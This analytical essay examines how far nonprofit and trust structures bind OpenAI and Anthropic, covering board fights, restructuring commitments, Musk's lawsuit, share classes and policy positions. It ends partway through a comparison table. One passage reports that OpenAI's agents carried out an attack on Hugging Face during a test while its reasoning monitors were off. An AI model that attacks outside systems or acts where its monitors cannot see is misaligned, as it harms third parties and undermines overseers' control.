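No investor had a vote on the decision. Some explored a lawsuit, but they had accepted terms that put the mission above their returns. Their leverage was commercial. Microsoft supplied the computers that OpenAI used to train and run its models, and held a licence to the technology. Within three days its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues.

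Microsoft's offer of jobs made the staff's threat to leave believable. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Many also had money at stake, because investors had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. They may also have admired Altman, or resented the board's refusal to explain its decision. Sutskever also signed, three days after voting for the dismissal.

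Five days after dismissing Altman, the directors agreed to his return rather than keep legal control of a company with hardly any staff. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. Evidence from Musk's lawsuit later included text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of labour, philanthropic and civic groups, thinks the messages raise serious questions about whether Microsoft hand-picked the board, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

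The dismissal was an imperfect test of whether a nonprofit board can put safety before profit. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for the new board, concluded that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. A board that clearly explained a specific danger might have kept more staff support. Still, the employees and the supplier would have had the same financial reasons to object if the board had stopped a profitable product.

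### The plan to end nonprofit control

Investors soon also gained contractual leverage. According to Mint, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more conventional for-profit company without profit caps. That December, OpenAI announced a plan that would have met this condition. A public benefit corporation would have run the business, while the nonprofit hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more control than any other minority shareholder.

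An organisation that the nonprofit's directors controlled proposed this plan, and the resistance came from outside. In Delaware, the attorney general legally represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings began a review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser. She worked with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two officials.

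OpenAI's managers may have had their own reason to change course. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting powers, possibly to fend off a takeover bid from Musk. A board with sole power to appoint the directors can keep out a hostile buyer as well as protect a mission.

The reversal also left a gap, because Delaware law lets the directors of a public benefit corporation choose profit over purpose, even if a charity appointed them. Dorff and Whitmer (2025) pointed this out that June in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*. Both had signed an open letter against the original plan. They wanted the company's charter to give the mission absolute priority, and they got part of what they asked for.

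### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

In October 2025 Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General's Office (2025). The two documents contain largely the same commitments. The table shows what changed, drawing on Not For Private Gain's comparison.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
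|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission rank above profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the whole business | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints directors and approves safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No, apart from the powers above |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, worth $130 billion, plus a warrant |

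Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, because it holds a special class of shares, Class N. As long as it holds them, the company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission or to let any other shares vote for directors. The Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares.

Other shareholders need a two-thirds vote to remove a director, and they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about nine-tenths of all the other shares would have to vote for it. New share issues could lower that figure by diluting the Foundation's stake.

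On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the usual balancing duty, but OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security". Suppose its directors are deciding whether to oppose a state bill requiring independent audits. They must ignore what the audits would cost investors if this is a safety issue, but may consider that cost if it is a matter of government relations. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying. This is probably the agreement's most important gap for anyone judging OpenAI's policy statements.

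The Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. This is a real increase in power. When OpenAI set it up in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024), the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was a member. It now belongs to the Foundation, and its chair cannot sit on the company's board. The committee's powers come from a September 2024 board resolution and a contract between the Foundation and the company, neither of which OpenAI has published.

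The Foundation must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes. In California it must do so at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a material reduction in its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The notice gives the state time to go to court over these changes, but no power to veto them. Senior managers must also be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

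The attorneys general have interests of their own. Both are elected, and the California memorandum begins with several paragraphs about jobs, tax revenue and OpenAI's growth in the state. The first commitment it lists is to keep the company's headquarters there. An attorney general who wants OpenAI to stay in California may hesitate to threaten it later.

### Is the control real?

Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions and called the result a substantial improvement on the 2024 plan, though "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". The old structure reserved control of AGI for the nonprofit and excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. Under the new agreement, Microsoft keeps some commercial rights to OpenAI's products through 2032, even after AGI is achieved. The coalition also worries that the Foundation's warrant rewards the Foundation for speed,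 even though its committee is supposed to decide when to slow down.

Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, was harsher, calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Taylor, who now chairs both boards, had already addressed this kind of criticism when he announced the restructuring, writing that the nonprofit remained in control and now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* reports both views.

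Taylor and Weissman were partly talking about different things. Taylor could point to the nonprofit's legal powers and $130 billion stake, while Weissman wanted to see it use those powers against the company's commercial interests. The dismissal in 2023 was arguably an attempt to do that, but it failed.

Better evidence against Weissman came in May 2026, when Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in Musk's lawsuit. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He reported no pushback from the company. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this encouraging but notes that nobody outside the company knows when or why the committee used its powers. The lack of pushback could mean that the company accepts the committee's authority, or that the delays were short and had little effect on the company.

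The break-in at Hugging Face that summer is evidence in the other direction. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by the agents to one of the company's tests, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The company's monitors for the agents' reasoning were not running on those tests. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, so these decisions were within its remit, but it may not have known about them. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee the investigation.

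A committee of part-time directors can easily miss things in a company with thousands of employees. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to give away money. Taylor testified that the public benefit corporation "does AI research and ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. That is an odd way for the nonprofit's chair to describe it, since its committee can halt a release.

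### The promise of separate directors

Kolter was at first the only Foundation director without a seat on the company's board, and the Delaware Department of Justice secured a promise that there would be at least two such directors within a year. By early September 2026 there was still only one, because Vélez and Vince had joined both boards in July. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connects their appointment with a possible stock market listing.

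OpenAI kept the promise on 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee.

California's wording differs slightly, requiring that at least one "current" nonprofit director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, appointing Christiano was not enough, and one of the existing directors should have given up a company seat. But "current" may just be loose drafting, and even OpenAI's critics have not insisted on the stricter reading. *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by campaigners who had written to Bonta in May, says Christiano's appointment met the minimum requirement "but not the intent", since nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

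Those nine have to act for the charity in one meeting and for the company in another. If the company's board wants to release a model and the Foundation's board has to decide whether to replace the directors responsible, most of those voting will be judging themselves. The agreements require annual training on these conflicting duties and a majority of independent directors on the company's board, but that board decides who counts as independent. Vélez and Vince both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

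Christiano's appointment is still more than a formality. He has said that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*. If OpenAI had wanted a quiet committee, it could have chosen someone more agreeable. But it chose him seven weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face incident, when it badly needed to look serious about safety.

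### The word "safely"

In its tax filing for 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It dropped "safely" and the phrase about financial return from the filing for 2024, released in November 2025. A scholar writing in Mint considers this a significant shift, particularly because OpenAI was becoming more focused on profit and faced several lawsuits over the safety of its products. *OpenAI Report Card* links the change to the closure of four safety teams over roughly two years.

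Others give the wording less weight. Not For Private Gain, a critic of OpenAI, lists the company as complying with its promise to leave the mission unchanged. The legally important text is in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and the attorneys general required that mission to stay in place. OpenAI's 2018 charter also already used the shorter wording, describing the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and covering safety under a separate heading.

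The change in the tax filing therefore probably removed no legal protection. A rule that directors must consider only the mission on safety questions protects more than the word "safely" did. But directors now have to interpret what the mission requires on safety, and most of them also serve the company. The deletion of the phrase about financial return may be more revealing, because by 2024 the phrase no longer believably described OpenAI.

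### Musk v. Altman

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, claiming that they had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning the charity into a commercial business. He accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the court to redirect $150 billion to a charitable trust, remove Altman, and undo the for-profit structure.

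OpenAI called the suit "baseless" and part of a pattern of harassment, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers took the central claim more seriously. She refused to block the restructuring in 2025, but wrote that it was "a toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports.

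At the trial in spring 2026, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that Daniel Hemel and John Coates, law professors at New York University and Harvard, told the court they saw no problem with the for-profit arm, arguing in part that it had created enormous value for the nonprofit. The two sides disagreed about what the charity was for. If its purpose was to have money to give away, the for-profit arm had been a great success, but if it was supposed to control how AGI is built, it could become very rich and still fail.

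The jury never reached that question because it found that Musk had sued too late. It returned this unanimous verdict on 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours. The time limit for the charitable trust claim was three years, and he had filed in August 2024, so he could not rely on harm from before August 2021. Musk argued that the breach was complete only when Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the profit caps. OpenAI pointed out that it had set up the for-profit arm in 2019. The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims.

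OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the verdict was "substantive" and that OpenAI was a "mission-driven organization". Musk said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity". The jury made no finding about OpenAI's mission, and it did not find that the two men had enriched themselves in this way.

Musk is not a very credible advocate for nonprofit control. In 2018 he proposed taking over OpenAI himself, possibly by merging it into Tesla. He later founded a competitor, xAI, which gave up its benefit corporation status three months before he filed the suit. None of this shows that his claims were wrong, and the documents and testimony the case made public are useful whatever his motives were.

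He promised to appeal, but that may be difficult. Gonzalez Rogers said there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding, which was a question of fact, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Other claims in the case, mainly about competition, are still pending, so Musk asked the court on 19 May for a separate final judgment that he could appeal at once. By about October the court had not entered one and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. The parties were also in mediation. (The appeal described in International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* belongs to a separate case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.)

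### Citing the mission in policy debates

OpenAI (2026) opened its June 2026 public policy agenda with its mission and said that its principles shape how it engages in public policy. A legislator has reason to give this some weight, but not much. The nonprofit board's most important decision, made in 2023, was reversed, and two public officials had to stop a later plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The powers it kept apply mainly to safety and security decisions. If OpenAI tells a committee that a group of directors can halt a dangerous model, that power is real, and the group has apparently used it to delay releases. A claim that the mission explains OpenAI's position on a tax or liability bill is less credible, because no known rule stops its directors from putting investors first on those issues.

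The attorneys general also made the company adopt OpenAI's charter as its guiding principles, including the promise to help a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI. But that promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so according to Not For Private Gain it is not legally binding. OpenAI has given little indication of how it would carry out the promise.

The next test of the Foundation's control will be OpenAI's stock market listing, planned for 2027. The prospectus should show whether the Class N shares keep their powers and whether the committee's contract with the company stays in force. If the Foundation agrees to weaken its Class N rights to please investors, it will have to notify the attorneys general first, and they will have to decide whether to oppose the change.

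If the committee keeps its powers, a harder test would come when it wants to hold back an important model and the delay would hurt the share price. Outsiders would also be more likely to hear about it, because a listed company has to disclose far more to its investors than OpenAI does now. The public learned about Kolter's two formal requests only because Musk sued.

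## How far Anthropic's trust binds the company, with comparisons

Anthropic has already gone through a stock market listing like the one OpenAI plans for 2027, so it has had to tell investors who can overrule whom. Its prospectus warns that it "cannot assure" them it will achieve its "Company Purpose", a term that appears 42 times in 318 pages, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Lawyers put such caveats in every prospectus, so this one is much less informative than the voting rules, which determine whether anyone could make Anthropic put safety first when its managers or investors would rather not.

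### Five classes of shares

The table combines Anthropic's prospectus with details from Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to money |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | One per share, 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
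| F | One share, held by a company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors outside the trust's majority | No |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

The co-founders together own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, according to the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That is roughly a tenth of the company, but the Class F share lets them decide every general vote. Each co-founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share. If they cannot reach a majority, it follows the split among Class A votes. Public shareholders therefore decide only when the founders are deadlocked. The prospectus justifies this arrangement by describing the co-founders as "distinctly equipped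 to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

A co-founder can give away 98% of their shares and still take part. But if fewer than three of the seven remain in the founders' company for 90 days, the Class F share disappears. Anthropic's board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to Reuters, which would slow a hostile takeover. The trust's share has no end date. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to run it afterwards.

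### The trustees and the seventh director

Anthropic chose the first five trustees in 2023. One was Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting the company. Four of the five places are currently filled. The trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

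The prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended fields of expertise, but none of these four made a career in it. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Bernanke led a central bank through a financial crisis, which gave him useful experience of making unpopular decisions. But the trustees would probably need to rely on others to judge whether a particular model was dangerous.

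Hardly anyone could sue the trustees for neglecting the mission. The trust's lawyers wrote in 2023 that the trust could be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical essay, quotes this passage. The company and its stockholders both have money at stake, and the public cannot sue.

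The trust's majority on the board may also be less secure than it looks. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but cannot appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Head Topics uses AI to summarise other outlets' reporting, so its account deserves some caution. But Anthropic writes on the prospectus's cover that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors, which leaves room for an exception, and Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, sits on the nominating committee.

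The trust was slow to use its power over the board. It gained the right to choose a majority of directors once Anthropic had raised $6 billion, and the company had raised several times that by February 2026. Yet the business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes that the trust's appointees did not become a majority until 14 April 2026.

In May one of them, the software executive Jay Kreps, resigned. The trust had not replaced him by 7 October, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong contributor's guide to the company's rules, was published. So for almost five months, only three of the six sitting directors were the trust's choices. Under the certificate of incorporation in force by then, the chief executive could break a tie.

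Sources disagree about which three directors these are. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) lists Daniela Amodei among the trust's appointees as of April. loops infers instead that the trust appointed Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and that ordinary shareholders elected Amodei. If Fried and Reiter are right, the trust's first majority included a co-founder.

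One change did strengthen the trust. Loops found that the September 2026 certificate no longer contained a rule from earlier versions, which required the approval of 61% of the directors, or of one director chosen by investors, for certain matters listed in an unpublished agreement. Under that rule, the trust's appointees could not have approved those matters alone, because four directors out of seven are only 57%.

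### Who could delay a model?

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would bring in $2 billion a month, and some of its safety staff want six more months of tests. The delay would cost about $12 billion in revenue.

If the founders support the delay and shareholders oppose it, the delay goes ahead. Public shareholders cannot outvote the Class F share, and Amazon and Google have no votes. Shareholders with a large enough stake could sue, but they would probably lose because Delaware law gives directors wide discretion.

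Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Twitter as a contrast in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. He argues that Elon Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had distrusted him. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse money.

Suppose the founders want to release the model and the trustees want to delay it. The trustees have no veto over releases. According to loops, the company has to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Notice only helps if the trustees can get the board to act. They can try to persuade the directors, and can replace the three they elect directly. If those three vote to delay the release and the three elected with the founders' votes vote to go ahead, the seventh director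 decides.

If the seventh director supports the delay, the board can order it by four votes to three, and the same four could dismiss Amodei if he refused to comply. If the seventh director wants to release the model, the trustees cannot appoint someone else without the consent of the founders' nominating committee. So, if Head Topics reports the rule correctly, the trust can force a delay only with the help of a director whom that committee accepted.

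Even if the trustees won the vote, their decision might not stand. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Staff could also threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023, and a $12 billion loss of revenue would give many of them a financial reason to do so.

Anthropic's structure therefore protects cautious founders from investors much better than it protects the public from incautious founders. This affects how much weight to give the company's statements. If Dario Amodei tells Congress something that hurts sales, shareholders cannot replace him. But if he plays down a risk because he has misjudged it or wants to stay ahead of OpenAI, the trust is a weaker safeguard. The co-founders may be unusually public-spirited, and they have pledged most of their equity to charity, but each still holds shares worth about $20 billion at the offering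 price.

### Can stockholders end the trust?

Fried and Reiter write that a large enough majority of investors can end the trust without the trustees' agreement, a power they call a "kill switch". Loops looked for this power in the certificate of incorporation and did not find it. The certificate allowed the trust's share to become an ordinary one only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholders consented. An earlier reading, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, had also concluded that the share would last until the trust chose to convert it.

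These findings are compatible, because the certificate governs the share while a separate trust agreement governs the body that holds it. Fried and Reiter rely on the trust's lawyers, who in 2023 described the stockholders' power as a "failsafe" and explained that the required majority would grow over time. Loops also presumed that the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published, contained such a power. Stockholders who could rewrite that agreement could install trustees willing to give up the share, without first changing the certificate.

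The size of the required majority is harder to establish. According to Longterm Wiki, which uses an AI model to check its entries, an earlier certificate allowed the trust's rights to be changed with the approval of either 75% of certain shares or 85% of the voting power. Those figures may no longer apply.

The prospectus seems to have changed who can use the kill switch. Mowshowitz reads it as now requiring both the founders and the employees, who presumably vote through their Class E shares. Public shareholders could not use it alone, since Anthropic tells them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any stockholder vote. The prospectus also covers what happens if the Class T share ceases to exist. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, but people without a financial stake would no longer choose most of the board.

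The trust can be overridden, though probably not by Wall Street investors. Fried and Reiter's description of investors as having that power fitted Anthropic when they studied it in May better than it fits the company now that it is listed.

Anthropic has emphasised different sides of this arrangement to different audiences. It tells the public that the trust helps hold it to its mission. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that when investors and customers asked in November 2023 whether Anthropic might face a crisis like OpenAI's, its general counsel, Brian Israel, answered that it could not. Both claims can be true, because the trustees can influence the board but cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. This limit on their power reassures investors, but it should make everyone else a little less confident in the trust.

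### The Ben & Jerry's precedent

Fried and Reiter think that mission guardians may do better if someone can remove them. They argue that guardians can do too much as well as too little. Most critics fear that guardians will do too little, and Fried and Reiter accept that this could happen. AI companies need investors' money, their founders and employees own shares, and directors with no financial power may give way to all of them.

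Investors cannot vote such guardians out. A company also cannot easily reward them for succeeding, because benefit to humanity has no measure as clear as profit. Guardians who choose a bad plan may therefore pursue it until they have hurt investors and defeated their own mission, an outcome Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies created a board of independent directors who chose their own successors. Unilever controlled the brand's finances and operations, but the directors could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The arrangement worked without a public quarrel for about two decades.

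In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's independent directors announced that the company would not renew the licence of the business that sold its ice cream in Israel. Unilever objected. Boycotts followed, several American states sold their Unilever investments, and the chief executive eventually resigned. Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the months after the announcement, according to Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, though the boycotts may not have caused all of the decline.

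The directors' decision to end the sales led Unilever, in 2022, to give the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as Magnum, which has since reduced Ben & Jerry's independent board. Magnum accused the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, of serious misconduct and declared her ineligible to serve. Ben & Jerry's co-founder Ben Cohen accused Magnum of dismantling the board and destroying the social mission, according to CFO Brew's *Magnum Ice Cream trims Ben and Jerry’s board* (2026). The independent directors had strong formal rights to restrain the business, but Unilever and then Magnum owned it.

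OpenAI is Fried and Reiter's second example. In their account, its directors fired Altman at least partly because they thought the mission required it. He returned, most of the directors left, and some of the most safety-minded researchers later started companies that could compete with OpenAI. Fried told Gioino that the attempt to increase safety seemed to have reduced it.

Fried and Reiter argue that a kill switch should make trustees more careful, because trustees who know that stockholders can remove them will avoid steps that almost every stockholder would consider unreasonable. Stockholders would probably not use the switch if humanity really were in danger, because they would not want the disaster either and might fear public criticism or government intervention. The disadvantage is that trustees might hold back even when they are right.

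(Hershey and Novo Nordisk have done well for decades under the control of a charitable trust and a foundation. Fried and Reiter do not find this reassuring, because those bodies mostly need the companies to make money, to pay for a school in one case and medical research in the other. Their missions seldom conflict with profit.)

### Testing the argument on three companies

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with guardians whose mission clashed sharply with investors' interests from the start. The two that had no kill switch, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, both had a crisis, while Anthropic, which has one, has not. This fits their theory but would also fit many others.

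Anthropic's structure has had little opportunity to fail. The trust's appointees first made up a majority of the board in April 2026, while Ben & Jerry's took about 21 years to reach its crisis. Fried says that Anthropic is untested, and that others might copy its structure if it works for 10 or 15 years.

A kill switch that let investors remove the guardians would also probably not have saved either mission once the fight had begun. Unilever could act because it controlled the business, and OpenAI's staff could act because Microsoft had offered them jobs. A kill switch would have ended both disputes sooner, on much the same terms. It would have helped the mission only if the prospect of removal had led the directors not to act, or to prepare more carefully.

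The two cases support a more modest conclusion, that guardians are unlikely to win if employees, suppliers or owners can stop the company from functioning. Anthropic's trustees need its founders and staff to cooperate, whatever the trust agreement allows. To delay a model, they would have to convince many of the people who built it.

Fried discloses that he has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. Readers therefore have reason to check his account of that dispute against others, but the argument about incentives does not depend on it.

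Fried and Reiter also doubt that one or two companies with guardians can do much for the public, because others will take up any profitable projects those companies abandon. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it weakened its best-known safety promise.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, stated that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models became more capable than the safeguards could handle. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a blog post on the policy's history, compares the policy to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. It cites a longtime critic who says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast".

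In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, citing competition. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Fried and Reiter quote, Anthropic had previously paused work on models that it could classify as dangerous, but would no longer pause if a competitor released a comparable or better model.

A reasonable argument for this is that holding back Claude may do little to reduce the danger if a rival's equally dangerous model is already available, and could leave the most advanced research to a less careful company. Anthropic still takes this view of slowing down. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry.

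Critics reply that the promise was supposed to resist competitive pressure. Suppose five companies each promise to pause unless a rival has gone further. As soon as one breaks its promise, the other four can continue without breaking theirs, so the least careful company sets the pace for all five. The organisers of the MisAnthropic Statement were among those who objected to the change.

The change makes Anthropic's promises about its future conduct less credible, because the company reserved the right to rewrite this one and did so when keeping it might have become expensive. It does not show that Anthropic's earlier warnings were false.

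The trust did not prevent the most important known weakening of Anthropic's safety commitments. The trustees' part in the decision is not publicly known, and they may have objected in private or agreed with the change. The directors they had chosen were not yet a majority of the board, so those directors could not have blocked it alone. *The Filing*, an anonymous essay on thesythesis.ai, criticises the trust for staying silent and links the change to an ultimatum from the Pentagon at about the same time, but the timing is weak evidence of a connection.

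### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic did accept a loss when it refused to drop its restrictions on how the Department of War could use Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded with sanctions under two supply-chain laws, according to Askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

On 27 August 2026, a federal district court in northern California ruled that the supply-chain designation was unlawful retaliation against Anthropic and closed the case, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The ruling can be appealed, and it does not oblige the department to buy anything from Anthropic.

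Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth about $100 million a year, and the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, so it could afford to lose the agreement alone. The designation could have cost much more by scaring away customers who also sell to the military, and Anthropic took that risk before it knew how a court would rule.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told La Nación that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic passed such a test in the dispute over its restrictions, but nothing made public suggests that the trustees had to force the decision. The founders seem to have wanted to keep the restrictions anyway, so the dispute is almost no evidence of what the trust would do if they wanted to drop them.

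### DeepMind and xAI

DeepMind's history shows what can happen without a trust. Google bought the company in 2014, and DeepMind's founders later spent years negotiating for more independence. One of their proposals was a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought a single company should not control powerful AI. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that the talks had ended without an agreement. Because the founders had already sold the company, they could not insist on autonomy. Anthropic set up its trust while its founders could still choose the terms on which they took investors' money.

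xAI had a formal commitment and abandoned it when it gave up its benefit corporation status in 2024. It had no independent body with seats on its board to object.

The comparison with xAI is the best argument for Anthropic's trust. The founders' 50.1% of the vote might be enough to end Anthropic's public benefit status, unless the charter requires more. But Delaware law also requires the board to approve a charter change before stockholders vote on it, so the trust's directors could block the change if they voted together. The trust may therefore be able to stop Anthropic from quietly giving up its mission, even though it cannot force the company to be careful.

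### What would show that the trust binds

The full text of the trust agreement would settle some of the uncertainty, including who can amend it and by what majority. The voting agreement, which loops thinks might restrict the trust's choice of directors, would also settle some of it. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), Bilanz's German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust as opaque four days before the prospectus appeared.

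The trustees' choices would be stronger evidence. They could fill every board seat promptly and appoint someone who has publicly disagreed with the founders. If the nominating committee blocked their candidate for the seventh seat, the trustees could say so publicly. They could also order an outside review of the company's next risk report, since METR found that the August report understated how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating.

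A successful trust may be hard to recognise, because founders who expect the trustees to object might drop a reckless plan before anyone outside the company hears of it. To outsiders, that would look the same as having trustees who never ask for anything. The trustees could show the difference by publishing a yearly account of what they asked the company to change and whether it did, even if they had to leave out commercial secrets.

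The most convincing evidence to outsiders that the trust binds the company would be the trustees winning an expensive disagreement with the founders. For example, the founders might want to sell a model, but the company would not release it until the trustees were satisfied.

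## Whether policy positions follow commercial interest

Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic knows whether the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's trustees have ever changed their company's position on a bill. But most of the positions are public, and companies with different structures have responded to the same proposals. If nonprofit control or a trust affects what a company tells legislators, OpenAI and Anthropic should take different positions from Google and Meta, especially on bills that would be expensive to comply with.

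Self-interest can explain almost any position in hindsight. An observer can say that a company opposed a bill to save money or supported it to burden rivals. The table therefore applies the same prediction to every company. A self-interested company opposes laws that would require much more than it already does, tolerates laws that require its existing practices, and supports laws that mainly hurt competitors. It also prefers one national law to many state laws.

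### Nine policy questions

| Measure | What the companies did | What commercial interest would predict | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2022–23 | OpenAI, Google and Microsoft sought lighter duties for general-purpose models | Opposition to strict duties | Yes |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic sought changes, then gave lukewarm support; Musk supported it | Opposition from all | Yes for OpenAI, Google and Meta; partly for Anthropic; no for Musk |
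| California's SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI wanted compliance with other rules to count instead; trade groups with Google and Meta as members sought changes | Tolerance, since the developers already published safety policies | Yes for Anthropic; the others resisted more than predicted |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Anthropic criticised an early version; Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the final one | Opposition to the early version, tolerance of the final one | Yes |
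| Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI supported it | Mild dislike of the audits, but approval of similar rules across states | Roughly |
| Massachusetts bill, 2026 | Anthropic supports it; OpenAI and Google oppose it | Opposition | Yes for OpenAI and Google; doubtful for Anthropic |
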